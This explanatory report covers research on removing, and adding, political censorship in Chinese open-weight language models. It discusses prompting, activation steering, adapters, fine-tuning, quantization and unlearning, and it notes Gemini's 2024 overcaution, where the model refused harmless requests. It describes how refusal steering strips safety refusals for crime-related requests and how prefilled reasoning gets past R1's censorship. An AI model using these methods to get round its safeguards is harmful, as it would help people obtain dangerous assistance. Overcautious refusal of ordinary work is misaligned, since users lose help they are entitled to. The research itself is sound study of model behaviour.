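Fine-tuning the largest Chinese models would have needed far more hardware, so the researchers tried prompting techniques on three of them instead: an updated R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights. All three had scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. Their scores rose considerably when the researchers put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the sensitive one. R1's reasoning even included the user's wide range of factual questions as a reason to answer the next one. Adding these examples takes almost no extra resources, but it has to be repeated in every conversation.

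No technique removed every falsehood. Even the best result for the smaller Qwen model left 27% of the facts missing or contradicted. The list of facts also used American models as its standard, since it included a fact only if one generated it and another confirmed it.

### Steering a model while it runs

Activation steering changes a model's internal signals while it is writing, without changing its weights. Frank had used a form of it on Qwen3-8B when he tried to remove the model's signal for "sensitive", and the model produced Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen. To steer refusals, researchers find the direction that separates the signals for prompts the model refuses from those for prompts it answers. They then push the signals along that direction, towards refusing or towards answering, and the model works as it did before once they stop.

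García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, used a gentler method than Frank. They made small changes across several layers and used a program to search for the settings least likely to disturb ordinary answers. All three work at Multiverse Computing, a company that also publishes corrected copies of Chinese models.

An OpenAI model judged the answers and counted propaganda, changes of subject and important omissions as refusals too. By this broad definition, a Qwen3 model with 80 billion weights refused 92% of 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics. Steering reduced that to 24%. The model still refused 99 of 100 requests for plainly harmful material, such as help with fraud, the same number as before.

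Smaller models did worse:

| Qwen3 model | Political refusals, original | Political refusals, steered | Harmful requests refused, original | Harmful requests refused, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion weights, reasoning | 92.4% | 23.8% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 billion weights, reasoning | 81.5% | 34.7% | 98% | 78% |
| 4 billion weights, no reasoning | 89.1% | 32.7% | 99% | 55% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that a large model represents political refusals and safety refusals separately, while a small one represents them together, so that reducing one also weakens the other. This is plausible, but they tested only one large model, and it differs from the small ones in design as well as size. Even that model, with 80 billion weights, lost some safety refusals when the team worked out the direction from prompts about China alone. Its political refusals fell to between 27% and 55%,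 depending on the method, but it refused only 81% to 91% of the harmful requests. The model kept all its safety refusals only when the team added thousands of prompts on other subjects, including mathematics, programming and everyday conversation, and used its most elaborate method.

The researchers considered 30% to 40% a reasonable target for political refusals, because some of the 340 prompts could count as incitement to insurrection. They treat the steered model's 24% refusal rate as complete success, but by their own reasoning the model may have answered some requests that it should have refused. Its score on a set of engineering questions also fell from 76.9% to 67.7%, although its scores in grade-school mathematics and health barely changed.

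The researchers did not measure accuracy, which is the paper's biggest gap. Steering can only bring out what a model already contains, so if the training text gave a single viewpoint, the steered model can offer only that viewpoint. The researchers think this is rarely a problem, because their heavily censored Qwen model still contained considerable knowledge and several perspectives. They may be right, but Frank's Qwen3-8B also stopped refusing, and only 1% of its answers were accurate. A test that counts refusals could have scored many of its invented histories as successes.

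The same tool can add censorship. The team pushed in the opposite direction and raised the 80-billion-weight model's refusals on world politics from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on other subjects. The questions included whether the EU would be better off without Ursula von der Leyen as president of the European Commission, and whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. At 72%, the model also refused ordinary requests somewhat more often, and an attempt to reach 100% made it almost useless. The researchers present this as a safety feature for companies that don't want their chatbots to discuss politics, but a government could use it to censor political topics.

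### A small addition that nudges the final answer

Steering failed in another experiment. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, used it to try to make a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights rate true statements as more likely than false alternatives. The test covered five facts in areas such as terrorism detection and financial fraud, and none of the 30 combinations of layer and strength corrected any of them.

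This doesn't contradict *Refusal Steering*. Five facts are very few, and Sanchez used a base model, which hasn't been through post-training and so has had little training in refusing anything. García-Ferrero and colleagues steered finished models away from refusing, whereas Sanchez tried to change which of several statements a model ranked as most plausible. Steering may well be better at the first task than the second.

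Sanchez's own method was an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's signals just before it picks the next word. It had about 786,000 weights, and the rest of the model stayed as it was. Sanchez trained it on 15 facts about subjects such as Tibet, Hong Kong and Xi Jinping, then tested it on 16 others. The measure was:

*margin = log P(true statement) − log P(most likely false statement)*

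*P* is the probability the model assigns to a statement, so a positive margin means the model gives the true statement a higher probability than the false one. In three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, the adapter corrected all 15 facts it was trained on. On facts left out of its training, the margin was positive 11% to 39% of the time on average, depending on model size and adapter design.

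Sanchez compares this with about 6.5% for the models without an adapter, which would make it a modest success. But elsewhere in the paper, the unaltered 8-billion-weight model prefers the truth for 14 of the 31 facts, or 45%. Sanchez apparently calculated the two figures differently and does not reconcile them. If 45% is the right baseline, the adapter made that model worse on facts it was not trained on.

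The paper's explanation for the censorship is also doubtful. Sanchez argues that post-training suppressed knowledge the models still had, but the main tests used base models, so a slant in them more probably came from the pre-training text. Sanchez also found that the 8-billion-weight model preferred the truth for eight of nine facts in neutral wording but only one of five in provocative wording. However, the two wordings were tested on different facts. On Tiananmen, the neutral statement was that the government sent troops against protesters, while the provocative one was that China censors discussion of the massacre, and a model could have learned the first without the second.

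Sanchez tried the adapter on a finished chat model with three questions. The original model had deflected a question about Tiananmen by calling the details "complex and sensitive". With the adapter, the quoted part of its answer described widespread protests by citizens with political, social and economic concerns, which is an improvement, though it mentions no deaths. The new answer about Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, mentioned "counter-terrorism" and official statements. Sanchez counts this as more direct, but it could equally be closer to the government's account.

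Overall, these experiments favour fine-tuning. It recovered most of the listed facts from a small model, and Casademunt and colleagues checked them one by one. Steering is easier to try and easy to reverse, but its best result is in reducing refusals, and nobody has shown that the answers a steered model then gives are true.

### Corrected copies of newer models

Companies now publish corrected copies of Chinese models fairly regularly. Multiverse Computing released one of the 80-billion-weight Qwen model in December 2025, the same month as *Refusal Steering*. The company promised "identical behavior on non-censored prompts" in *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025). That claim would be hard to make for the steered version, because its engineering score fell. In July 2026, the company released corrected copies of GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B (Multiverse Computing, 2026). It says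 it removed the restrictions from the weights themselves, and reports the improvement on an internal benchmark.

Two more companies published corrected Qwen models in October 2026. Interpretic AI worked on Qwen3.8-27B, which had censored 98 of Pan and Xu's 113 sensitive questions. The corrected copy censored four. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report from the anoni.net community, Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published neither a paper nor code. Interpretic tested the political questions only in Chinese, and it cautions that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct.

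Hirundo, the company that found security differences in code written by Qwen3-Coder, has also corrected that model using what it calls behavioral unlearning, extra training that removes one kind of behaviour while keeping the model's other abilities. On its own benchmark of 500 questions, Hirundo classed 46.6% of the original model's answers as censored, biased or propagandistic, but only 4.0% of the corrected model's. Luria (2026), writing for Hirundo in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports a bigger fall for the company's version of Qwen3.6-35B, from 89.8% to 2.8%.

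Hirundo calls the process "Westernization". This is a franker name than "uncensoring", because it admits that the correction moves a model towards somebody's standard.

| Corrected copy | Made by | Method | Censored or slanted, original | Censored or slanted, corrected | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Perplexity | Fine-tuning on 40,000 answers | about 85% | 0% | Perplexity's own |
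| Qwen3.6-35B | Hirundo | "Westernization" | 89.8% | 2.8% | Hirundo's own |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Hirundo | "Westernization" | 46.6% | 4.0% | Hirundo's own |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Interpretic AI | "Targeted weight edit" | 86.7% | 3.5% | Pan and Xu's, in Chinese |

Each company measured its own product and had a commercial reason to find a large improvement. The four rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the questions and judges differ. Interpretic's claim would be the easiest to check, because Pan and Xu wrote the questions for a published study and anyone can download both the corrected copy and the original. As of 1 November, the day after the release, anoni.net had found no outside replication of Interpretic's result.

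Hirundo also tested whether its correction made the model's code safer. Luria's team ran its web-service test on the original and corrected versions of Qwen3-Coder, and each wrote more than a thousand programs. When the original was asked for secure code, attackers could still break into 74% of the programs it wrote for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a neutral customer. Luria reports that the correction closed this gap and two others, and that the model built working programs for ten other tasks about as often as before.

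According to anoni.net, the three gaps were no longer statistically significant after the correction, though that doesn't necessarily mean they closed. In a further comparison, the corrected model still wrote significantly weaker code for the American contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the model now responds to the type of organisation instead of the country. Hirundo had run the original model on its own machines, so the original difference did not come from an Alibaba filter. The experiment can't show whether anyone at Alibaba introduced the difference on purpose.

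A slant in a popular open-weight model can spread to products that other companies build on it. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026), also from Hirundo, examines decision models, the small models that companies use to decide what their AI systems may answer, search for or do. Many of the most popular are built on Qwen. Hirundo compared the models' ratings of 496 pairs of requests, each with one about China and a similar one about somewhere else. On a 100-point scale of how much a request should be restricted, Perplexity's decision model rated the requests about China 16 points higher. Perplexity had removed the censorship from one Chinese model in 2025, but by late 2026 it was offering another that still had some.

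Hirundo published corrections for 17 of these models on 29 November. Each is a small update to the part that came from Qwen, so a company can install it without rebuilding its product. By Hirundo's measurements, the corrections reduced the bias by 46% to 82%, leaving some in every model, and no model lost more than one percentage point of accuracy on a public set of 110,520 requests.

Instead of modifying the censored model, an outsider can train a different model on its output. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the company CTGT found no censorship carrying over to models distilled in this way, though its results don't explain why. The choice of the second model may partly explain it. Casademunt and colleagues considered testing a DeepSeek model distilled into Meta's Llama, but dropped it because it produced far fewer falsehoods than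 R1. They suspected the reason was that Llama had not been censored. The distilled DeepSeek model that gave slanted answers in Chinese in Frank's study was built on Qwen.

### Correcting bias in hiring decisions

Outsiders have used the same kind of internal change against demographic bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied models that decide which job applicants should get an interview. Bias is easier to define here than in an answer about Taiwan, because the model should treat two applications alike if they differ only in signs of the applicant's race or sex.

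Earlier research had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks found that the instruction worked in simple tests but failed when they made the task more realistic, for instance by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap in interview rates then reached 12%. In all the models tested, any bias that appeared favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The models included closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and open-weight ones from Google and Mistral.

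Removing names from the applications would not fully solve the problem, because the models could infer an applicant's background from details such as their college. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias, so reading it would not be enough either.

Karvonen and Marks then used a simple set of artificial examples to find the directions inside the open-weight models that corresponded to race and sex. They set the signal along each direction to the same neutral value for every applicant, because simply deleting it can disturb a model. The change also worked in the realistic tests. It usually cut the gap in interview rates to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, and the models largely kept their other abilities.

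Employers could use this method today if they run an open-weight model. Those who screen applications with GPT-4o or Claude can only write a better instruction, a remedy that failed, or ask the provider to change the model.

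## Whether the corrections hold, and what they cost

Perplexity found no censorship in R1 1776 when it tested the model for release in February 2025. Within two months, researchers using the company's API were getting DeepSeek's refusals again, after Perplexity had compressed the model to make it cheaper to run.

### Censorship that returned after compression

Rager and colleagues tested two copies of the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776, one storing each weight in 16 bits and the other in 8. The 8-bit copy refused questions in ten groups of politically sensitive subjects, including human rights, Taiwan and the COVID-19 pandemic, while the 16-bit copy refused none of them. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the 16-bit copy described the 1989 protests and who led them. The 8-bit copy returned an apology for not being able to answer, without any reasoning, as DeepSeek's own models do. A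 Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service was running the compressed 8-bit version. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Engineers call this kind of compression quantization. It rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values, so that the weight takes up less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the rule as:

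*Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ)*, where *Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹*

Here *w* is a weight, *N* is the number of bits, *max|w|* is the size of the largest weight in the group, and *Δ* is the gap between one permitted value and the next. Fewer bits mean wider gaps. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200, and a correction has moved another weight from 10 to 12. With 4 bits the gap is 25, so 10 and 12 both round to zero and the correction is lost. With 8 bits the gap is about 1.6, so 10 becomes 9.4, 12 becomes 12.5, and the correction remains. Real weights are far smaller, but the proportions work the same way.

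Zhang and colleagues studied unlearning, training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as the Harry Potter novels. Methods that preserved the model's other abilities left it with 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, and with 83% after 4-bit compression. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) found that such training moved the weights of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model by about 0.00003 on average. The gap between 4-bit values was 0.268, roughly 9,000 times as large.

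This explains only part of what happened to R1 1776, because Perplexity used 8 bits. In Zhang's experiments, 8-bit compression made almost no difference. Mishra and Mehreen say it can restore a good deal of knowledge in some configurations, so R1 1776 may have been one of those cases. Alternatively, R1's censorship may depend heavily on one early step, whether the model reasons or goes straight to an answer. Rager's team found that a distilled DeepSeek model had skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals they examined. If R1 1776 was almost equally likely to reason or skip it, even small rounding errors could have brought the censorship back.

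Testing one version of the model and putting another into service was a bigger mistake than relying on a fixed set of prompts. Rager and colleagues present the case as a failure of fixed tests, since their own search found refusals that Perplexity's 1,000 or so prompts had missed. But any list of censored topics would include Tiananmen, which the compressed copy refused to discuss. The remedy is to repeat the test on the version people will use. Perplexity can do that for its own service, but it can't check every compressed copy that other people make from its weights. Those copies matter most to users who can't afford the hardware for the full model.

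Correctors can also try to make changes large enough to survive rounding, at some risk to the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues trained more aggressively, but only on the parts of the model most closely connected with the unwanted text. The forgetting mostly survived 4-bit compression, but in one of four combinations the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. All these experiments concern removing knowledge, whereas Perplexity wanted to stop a model from withholding it. The trade-off may therefore not apply to political corrections.

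### Slants that survive retraining

A slant can also persist because the people who retrained the model were trying to change something else. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, looked for Chinese official positions in models that Japanese companies had adapted from Chinese ones. They found 19 of these adapted models with open weights, from six companies, built on Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's models. Qwen is popular in Japan because it handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use.

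Ito and Takaguchi asked 25 models 300 questions in Chinese. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to help companies meet the government's requirements. They counted an answer as evasive if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model".

| Group | Models tested | Evasive answers, average | Lowest and highest |
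|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 17 | 40.7% | 0% and 67.0% |
| Japanese adaptations of Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0% and 35.7% |
| Meta's Llama models | 4 | 5.8% | 0% and 21.3% |

The averages are weak evidence of inherited censorship. One question asked how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence, and a model with no Chinese training could reasonably refuse to answer it. One of the Llama models was more evasive than three of the four Japanese ones. The study doesn't compare each Japanese model with the Qwen model it was built from, so it can't show how much censorship the retraining removed.

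One of the Japanese models replied that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China". Another called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". They are unlikely to have picked up these positions from Meta's models. But people in Japan would normally ask in Japanese and might get less slanted answers, since other studies have found the strongest slant in Chinese.

Two of the four adapted models gave no evasive answers, and when Ito and Takaguchi read individual responses, they found much less of the Chinese government's language. Retraining can remove a slant, but the researchers couldn't work out why it had done so in only two cases. Three companies had further pre-trained the four models on Japanese text, apparently to adapt them to the language rather than to remove propaganda, so the two failures are little evidence of how well deliberate corrections work. They do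 show that a company can't assume its own training has replaced the original developer's politics.

Buyers may not know there is anything to check. Some of the adapted models were registered as "domestic base models" in a Japanese government programme. Many developers elsewhere also start from Qwen. It was the basis for 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a report by the Swedish government's Psychological Defence Agency.

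Deliberate corrections can also leave traces of the original bias. In October 2026 Ozerov reported that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen endorsed Beijing's positions less often than the originals, but that the original lean "can still creep out". Hirundo and Interpretic gave more optimistic figures for their own corrected Qwen models. Both reported that less than 5% of answers were still censored or slanted, but each company tested its model on a single set of questions.

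### Uncensored answers that are wrong

A model that stops refusing may still give a false answer. Frank's altered Qwen model, which replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, was an extreme case. A comparison by Naseh and colleagues suggests that R1 1776 has a milder form of the problem.

The team compared R1 1776 with a much cheaper way of getting answers from the original R1. Because R1 usually skips its reasoning when it censors a question, they supplied the opening words, "Okay, the user is asking", and let it continue. If it still stopped, they added the words again. R1 then answered 97.9% of the 10,030 prompts it had previously censored, while R1 1776 answered all of them. The team used R1 1776 through Perplexity's API, where Rager's team had seen refusals, so the comparison may have taken place after the fix.

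R1 1776 did worse on accuracy than the original R1. For 600 of the prompts, the researchers asked two OpenAI models which answer was more factually accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen Square and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. Qin's activism began in the late 1970s, and he signed the charter but did not write it.

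The judges had to prefer one of the two answers, so these percentages don't show how often either model was wrong. AI judges also make factual mistakes. But the result is a reason to doubt that a model has been fully corrected just because it answers every question. Perplexity's judges had looked for evasion, and the answer about Qin was not evasive.

Microsoft produced its own corrected copy of R1, *MAI-DS-R1*, soon after Perplexity produced R1 1776. According to the model card, Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 examples, in several languages, covering topics with reported biases. Microsoft tested both copies on 3,300 prompts, in 11 languages, that the original R1 had blocked. Both answered 99.3% of them (the card has "blocked", which must be a slip for "unblocked"). Microsoft's copy scored higher for the relevance of its answers. Microsoft also found that R1 1776 had become significantly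 worse at mathematics problems in Chinese, although Perplexity's own tests had shown almost no loss of ability. Microsoft had an interest in making a competitor look worse, but anyone with the hardware could repeat the test. The company warns that its own copy may still invent facts.

Gaps in the training text are harder to fix. Ito and Takaguchi describe a Chinese safety standard from February 2024 for companies that offer AI services to the public. It requires them to sample each source of training text and reject any source that is more than 5% "illegal or harmful". They must also leave out information that Chinese law censors or blocks, including Wikipedia. A model trained strictly by these rules could lack many facts. But the rules don't seem to have kept out the best-known subjects, since Casademunt and colleagues got censored Qwen models to supply facts about those subjects.

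Users can sometimes supply what a model leaves out by giving it a document to work from. Naseh and colleagues put the 1,965 articles from China Digital Times's archive into English, then had R1 summarise and translate them. They saw no sign of censorship, although R1 censored its answers to direct questions about the same subjects. A news organisation could therefore use even the original R1 to summarise reports about Xinjiang. This method doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot a simple question and doesn't know that anything is missing.

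### The corrector's own politics

Perplexity and Microsoft each decided which of R1's answers needed correcting. A list of topics reflects what the people who choose them know and care about. The China Media Project notes that an updated R1 produced a completely different list of forbidden topics when asked in Chinese. Someone correcting the model mainly in English could therefore miss much of what Chinese speakers encounter. Microsoft says its copy may retain biases from R1, particularly cultural and demographic ones.

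A correction also depends on where the new answers come from. According to the Azure catalogue entry for *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft used R1 itself to generate the reasoning and answers for the model's training examples. This avoids copying another American company's model, but it could preserve some of R1's slant. Perplexity may have overcorrected, since its model, R1 1776, made mistakes about the dissident Qin Yongmin that made his life seem more heroic than it was. Naseh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare answers from R1 and R1 1776 with those from OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and it rated the original R1's answers as closer 70% of the time. The researchers treated o3-mini-high as relatively unbiased about China, which is a political judgement. The result could also reflect differences in accuracy or style.

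Stanley claims only that open weights let people combat what a model's creators built into it, and they can do that while adding views of their own. This objection would therefore defeat a claim that outsiders can make a model neutral, but not Stanley's. It also applies to closed models, where one company chooses both the topics and the answers and nobody else can publish an alternative. Because DeepSeek released R1, Perplexity and Microsoft could correct the same model in different ways. Microsoft could then test Perplexity's version for lost abilities, while Naseh's team checked its facts and Rager's team checked how compression affected it.

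Having several correctors helps only if they disagree with one another. Perplexity and Microsoft are American companies, and Hirundo describes its work as "Westernization". A group of Taiwanese historians or Uyghur exiles would probably choose different topics and write different answers. But they would struggle to pay for retraining a model of R1's size, which Naseh and colleagues say is beyond academic budgets. More people could afford to retrain smaller models.

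Correctors can also lose interest. OpenRouter connects users to companies that host models, and its listing *MAI DS R1* shows that none of them has served Microsoft's copy there since 12 December 2025. The copy's weights are still on Hugging Face, but anyone who wants to use them now has to find a machine big enough for all 671 billion.

### Using the same methods to add censorship

Anyone who can reduce censorship in an open-weight model can also increase it. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, demonstrated both with a single method. They used activation steering, changing the model's internal signals like this:

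*h′ = h − p + λv*

Here *h* stands for those signals, and *p* is the part of them that lies along the refusal direction. Subtracting *p* puts the model at a neutral point, where it refuses about half the time. The operator chooses *λ*, a number between −1 and 1. Because the vector *v* points towards refusal, a positive *λ* makes the model refuse more often and a negative one makes it answer more often.

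The researchers tried this on eight models with between 1.8 and 8 billion weights. These are the results for four of them, as the average probability of a refusal:

| Model | Harmful requests, original | Harmful requests, *λ* = −1 | Ordinary requests, original | Ordinary requests, *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 7B | 94% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 6% | 1% | 100% |
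| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 11% | 1% | 93% |
| Meta's Llama 2 7B | 97% | 6% | 1% | 47% |

A censor has no use for a model that refuses every ordinary request, so Cyberey and Evans's experiment with a distilled DeepSeek model is closer to real censorship. The model skipped its reasoning for 75% of politically sensitive prompts, compared with 5% of harmful ones and 2% of harmless ones. The researchers found a direction for this behaviour as well. When asked about Taiwan's independence, the unsteered model upheld Beijing's position that there is only one China. At a steering strength of −0.5, it reasoned about the question and called it complex. At −1.5, it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation.

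The operator got three different positions by changing one number, so it would be a mistake to treat the last answer as the model's true opinion. Someone with the opposite politics could change the number in the other direction, and users would see only the answers. A company could even take a corrected copy, steer it back towards refusal on a few subjects, and still advertise it as uncensored.

Training can add a slant more selectively than steering can. Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 stock answers to make a small Qwen model censor most questions about Taiwan. If a company published the altered weights, outsiders could detect such a change by comparing them with the originals. Users of an altered model offered only through the company's own service would be in the same position as users of any closed model.

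### Safeguards against misuse

Cyberey and Evans took their harmful requests from collections that safety researchers use to check whether a model will help with crime. After steering, most of the models rarely refused these requests. The researchers point out that a dissident could use the method to read censored political material. A criminal could also use it to get help with phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them from people who misuse them.

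This objection is serious because refusals in an open-weight model offer little protection against someone determined to remove them. The method needs no retraining and works while the model runs. García-Ferrero and colleagues argue that their work adds little danger because models without safety features are already public. That argument may hold for today's models, but it is weaker for a future model that can do more harm, because older models without safeguards lack the new model's abilities.

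People can correct a model's political censorship and keep its safeguards. García-Ferrero and colleagues did this with their 80-billion-weight model, although their smaller models lost many of their safety refusals. While correcting R1, Microsoft added safety training with 110,000 examples from the published Tulu 3 data. In Microsoft's test of 320 harmful requests, the corrected copy produced less harmful material than either the original R1 or R1 1776. However, someone who wants a dangerous copy has no reason to use these careful methods.

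Some models also have few safeguards that a correction could remove. Cyberey and Evans found that three of DeepSeek's distilled models refused between 7% and 26% of harmful prompts, and between 25% and 44% of politically sensitive ones. They suggest that DeepSeek prioritized political restrictions over safety. On this evidence, removing every refusal from one of these models would remove more censorship than protection.

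*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) argues that researchers still lack systematic ways to tell a safety refusal from political censorship. It proposes removing the political content from a request and seeing whether the model then answers. Quelle and colleagues included factual criticisms of China in their test for a similar reason. A model that won't write propaganda about China may look well protected against misuse when it actually avoids the whole subject. Correcting such a model so that it answers will appear to weaken its safety.

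Closed models have a limited advantage here. Cyberey and Evans cite earlier research showing that users can assemble a forbidden answer from several permitted ones, which is possible with any model. But a company that runs its model as a service can watch for this, close accounts and improve its filters.

Developers could instead remove dangerous knowledge from the weights before releasing them, so that a model without refusals would have less to reveal. Zhang's results on compression show how easily this can fail. Newer methods seem more robust. *KUDA* (2026) reports that hazardous knowledge remained inaccessible after both 8-bit and 4-bit compression, though the 4-bit models lost some of their other abilities. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method largely held at 4 bits, although a score for knowledge of the removed news articles rose from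 19 to 29. Compression is a much easier test than retraining by an attacker, however, and the same paper cites a growing body of research in which simple attacks recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge.

If these methods become reliable, they will make it safer to release weights, but they will also give censors a better tool. A developer could use them to remove a model's knowledge of the Tiananmen massacre, and steering or honesty training would then have nothing to recover. Outsiders could still teach the model about the massacre from public accounts, as Perplexity did when it wrote new answers for R1 1776. Restoring detailed knowledge of how to make a weapon would probably be harder, because the material is more specialised and less of it is public.

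## What outsiders can change in a closed model

Outsiders cannot retrain the closed models of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic as Perplexity retrained R1. But they can influence these models in several ways, so Stanley's claim that nobody has "even a chance" of fixing a closed model goes too far. The ways differ mostly in how many people get better answers.

| Route | Who can use it | Whose answers change |
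|---|---|---|
| Better questions and personal settings | Any user | That user's |
| A system prompt or supplied documents | Customers with API access | Those of one application's users |
| Fine-tuning run by the provider | Customers the provider accepts | Those of one application's users |
| Publicity and complaint | Anyone | Everyone's, if the developer agrees |
| Purchasing terms | Large customers, above all governments | That customer's, and perhaps everyone's |
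| Law | Regulators, courts and people with a legal claim | Potentially everyone's |

Outsiders can use publicity, purchasing terms or law to persuade or force the developer to change the original model, but they can't change it themselves. Their other options leave the original unchanged.

### Instructions and supplied documents

The easiest correction is to tell the model how to answer. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out in a comment to an American regulator that chatbot users can write standing instructions, add their own source material, judge the answer and ask again. A company that reaches the model through an API can use a system prompt to give it instructions that apply to all the company's users.

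Instructions can make a model's answers seem less politically slanted. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and the raters saw less slant in them. The ratings measure how readers perceive the answers, and an ambivalent answer isn't necessarily more accurate.

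The evidence on demographic bias is mixed. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 2 to make decisions in 70 kinds of situation, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the age, race and sex of the person being judged. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal and that it should ignore these characteristics removed most of the differences. Karvonen and Marks later found that such instructions failed in more realistic hiring tests. An employer who checks an instruction on a few simple examples could easily conclude, wrongly, that it works.

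A system prompt can also bias a model by accident. Vals AI found that some models become more favourable to Beijing when the system prompt says the business is based in mainland China. A business might include that detail for unrelated reasons and never notice the effect.

Giving a model documents helps when it lacks or withholds a fact. This method got past R1's censorship, and it doesn't require access to the weights. A news organisation could connect a closed model to an archive of human rights reports and tell it to answer only from them. The organisation would then choose the sources, so any slant in the archive would appear in the answers.

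Documents won't help much if the model has the facts but declines the task. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, though it presumably had enough facts about him to do so.

Customers can't change some layers. No system prompt would have stopped Moonshot's filter from blocking questions before they reached Kimi K3. Developers also rank their own rules above their customers', so a customer can adjust a model's behaviour only within those rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. The ACLU (2026) cites the document's instructions not to produce gore and to base factual answers on reliable sources.

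### Fine-tuning run by the provider

Customers who need more than an instruction can pay some providers to fine-tune a private version of a closed model. OpenAI is ending this service in stages, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists:

- On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the chance to start.
- On 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days lost access.
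- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to train new versions.

Versions that customers have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. According to the tianpan.co blog post *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026), OpenAI's stated reason for the change is that newer models follow instructions so well that prompts are now cheaper and faster for most purposes. This may be true for tone and format, but prompts are less reliable for removing bias from hiring decisions.

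Customers had already had few models to choose from. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer wrote that ordinary fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. Bengio and colleagues had given GPT-5 as an example of a closed model that customers could fine-tune, but if this customer is right, most customers could not fine-tune it. OpenAI then scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Customers who could still train a correction in late 2026 were therefore probably applying it to a model from April 2025.

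In 2025 Google let its cloud customers fine-tune several Gemini 2.5 models. Anthropic allowed fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, through Amazon's cloud service, but not of its leading models.

Outsiders can change a closed model's political answers by fine-tuning it through the provider. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado trained one version of GPT-3.5 on writing from left-leaning publications such as *The Atlantic*, and another on writing from right-leaning ones such as *National Review*. On standard political questionnaires, each version's answers shifted toward the politics of its training material. Questionnaires are a crude measure, though, and Rozado was trying to add a slant rather than remove one.

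The results are also temporary, because OpenAI is scheduled to end access to all fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 on 23 October 2026. R1 1776 will keep working for anyone who has a copy and a large enough computer.

Providers also decide which training examples to accept. When OpenAI introduced fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in 2023, it said it would screen customers' examples for unsafe content. Such a screen wouldn't necessarily block political material, but it might reject frank answers about massacres or torture. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model doesn't need anyone to approve the examples.

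### Publicity

Outsiders who want to change the original model can try to embarrass its developer. This worked quickly with Google in February 2024. Users of its Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of historical figures and posted the results, which included Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained what had gone wrong. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, partly because earlier image generators had not, but it had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

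Google began to restore images of people in late August 2024, starting with some paying customers. Until then, nobody could use Gemini to make pictures of people, including users who had never seen the problem. Anyone could find the flaw, but only Google decided what had caused it, how to repair it and when the repair was good enough.

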